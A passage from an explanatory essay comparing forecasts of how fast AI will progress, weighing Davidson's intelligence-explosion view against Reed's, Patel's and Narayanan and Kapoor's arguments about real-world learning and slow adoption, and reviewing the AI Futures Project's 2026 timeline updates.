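The effect could also go the other way, because data quality may already have become harder to improve each year as it approached the level of the best experts. This would have slowed past progress by a growing amount. Once AI passed that level, the slowing would end, and progress would accelerate more than forecasts based on the past suggest. Davidson considers this possible but thinks a single slowdown is more likely.

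Past growth rates can't answer this question, because they come from years when companies could draw on human data. Reed cites two researchers who attribute most of the gains in training efficiency to better data rather than better algorithms, and Davidson thinks it quite plausible that better data account for a large share. If much of the past gain came from human experts and human writing, estimates of r, the return on research effort, may be too high for a period in which AI has to make its own data.

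A reader's comment on Forethought's essay suggests that good judgement about research at a moving frontier may require learning from few examples. AI might then need human-level sample efficiency before it could start the explosion that is supposed to produce that efficiency. Davidson expects AI to reach parity without it, using speed, large numbers and constant checking to make up for weak learning. If the reader is right, an explosion could take much longer to start than it would be delayed once under way.

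### Learning through wide use

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that AI could learn other jobs mainly from digital practice. Transformer quotes Patel as expecting that models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work in every field. But Patel also describes a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which wide use could itself cause rapid progress. Copies of one model would work in many jobs, learn from each and combine what they learned.

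Many copies of an AI could together learn very quickly this way. A million copies working around the clock would gain about 84,000 working years of experience each week. In jobs that give quick feedback, they would learn faster than any human profession could. But if a decision took a year to show results, all the copies would have to wait a year. An explosion of this kind would also be easier to notice than one inside a data centre, because AI would already be working throughout the economy.

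It depends on AI that can learn well on the job, which is also what Davidson hopes to develop. So Patel and Davidson disagree more about how much real work it would take to make a good learner than about what one could do. Reed's position also allows for a fast takeoff, if companies found a way to deploy AI quickly enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to the steps between an invention and its effects. They distinguish AI methods, such as language models, from the applications that developers build with them and the adoption of those applications. Methods can improve suddenly, but applications for risky tasks improve more slowly, as the long development of self-driving cars illustrates. Adoption depends on how quickly people change their habits and organisations change their procedures.

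Much of the knowledge that applications need is tacit, meaning that employees have it but have never written it down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to go through a separate cycle of trial and improvement in each industry and, for complicated tasks, in each organisation. New knowledge about people and societies may also require experiments on them, such as drug trials or changes in economic policy, and societies will not let AI companies run as many of these experiments as they like.

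One of their examples is software that the health-records company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. More capable AI might well have spotted that mistake by reasoning alone, so the example is weaker evidence about future developers than about past ones.

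Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption comes from the history of electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors made little difference to productivity. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. AI might speed up such changes by planning them, and new firms that use AI from the start might avoid some of them. Reed thinks AI companies might enter industries themselves, one after another, to get the data they need. They would still need buildings, licences and customers, but they wouldn't have to persuade an existing firm to reorganise.

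Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), which also announced a new research organisation. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast society changes. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones, and note that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote for one of their tests. They treat the delay caused by drug trials as the starting point for analysis and ask how much of the testing computers could replace.

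This version is compatible with a takeoff in AI research, so the remaining disagreement with Davidson is mainly about what happens afterwards. Davidson gives competitive industries about a year after a software intelligence explosion, while Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that large economic and social effects would take decades.

### What the forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts AI research and general ability separately. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They all expect one in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

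The dates come from several methods. One extrapolates recent progress in research taste (judgement about which experiments are worth running) and gives July or September 2027. Another extrapolates the productivity gains that staff at AI companies report and gives mid-2028. A more detailed model, limited to scenarios that match the acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic, gives February 2027.

These methods rely mainly on trends inside AI companies, so they account for slow learning from the outside world only where it has already held those trends back. METR's estimate was the largest influence on the forecast, and it rests on an index of many benchmarks. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that most of these tests have clear goals and checkable results. The estimate is therefore good evidence of faster progress on well-defined tasks, but much weaker evidence about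 the tasks that Reed thinks AI can't practise.

Reed's argument applies less to the forecast for AI research than to the forecast for general ability. AI companies do AI research every day, so they have the data and a place to test new skills. They have much less experience of insurance, farming or diplomacy. Lifland and colleagues allow for some delay, since they consider superhuman research likely in 2027 but put superhuman ability at virtually all tasks at around even odds.

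The group's dates moved a lot during 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the group's scenario. At that rate, the takeoff they had imagined for 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimate for AI that could replace human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the group's dates only slightly. Even the most aggressive version of their model at that time gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's report. They may well be right to change their minds after such a surprise, but the surprise is also a reason to doubt the precision of the new dates.

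Slower forecasts usually concern general ability or effects on the world:

| Source | What it forecasts | When | Assumption about real-world learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | Recent trends at AI companies continue |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Skills outside AI research follow within months |
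| Davidson | AI able to do most work in competitive industries | Within a year of a software intelligence explosion | Efficient learning methods transfer, and firms share data |
| Sceptics, as Transformer summarises them | The breakthroughs that general AI requires | Perhaps 5 years, perhaps 20 or more | AI needs large amounts of real-world data |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Large economic and social effects | Decades | Each industry needs its own trial and error |

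Some of these forecasts could all be right. Suppose AI replaces the best AI researchers in late 2027, takes three more years to match experts in other fields, and transforms most industries over the following fifteen years. Lifland and colleagues would then be right about AI research, the sceptics would be roughly right about general ability, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the economy.

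The three-year lag in that example depends on how much AI can learn inside a data centre. If Davidson is right about learning methods, the lag might shrink to months, but Reed's argument implies that it would last until AI had done enough real work. 80,000 Hours lists the difference between clean tasks and messy real-world work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI. The most useful measurement would be how much real experience each new model needs to learn an unfamiliar job, and whether that amount is falling as quickly as benchmark scores are rising.
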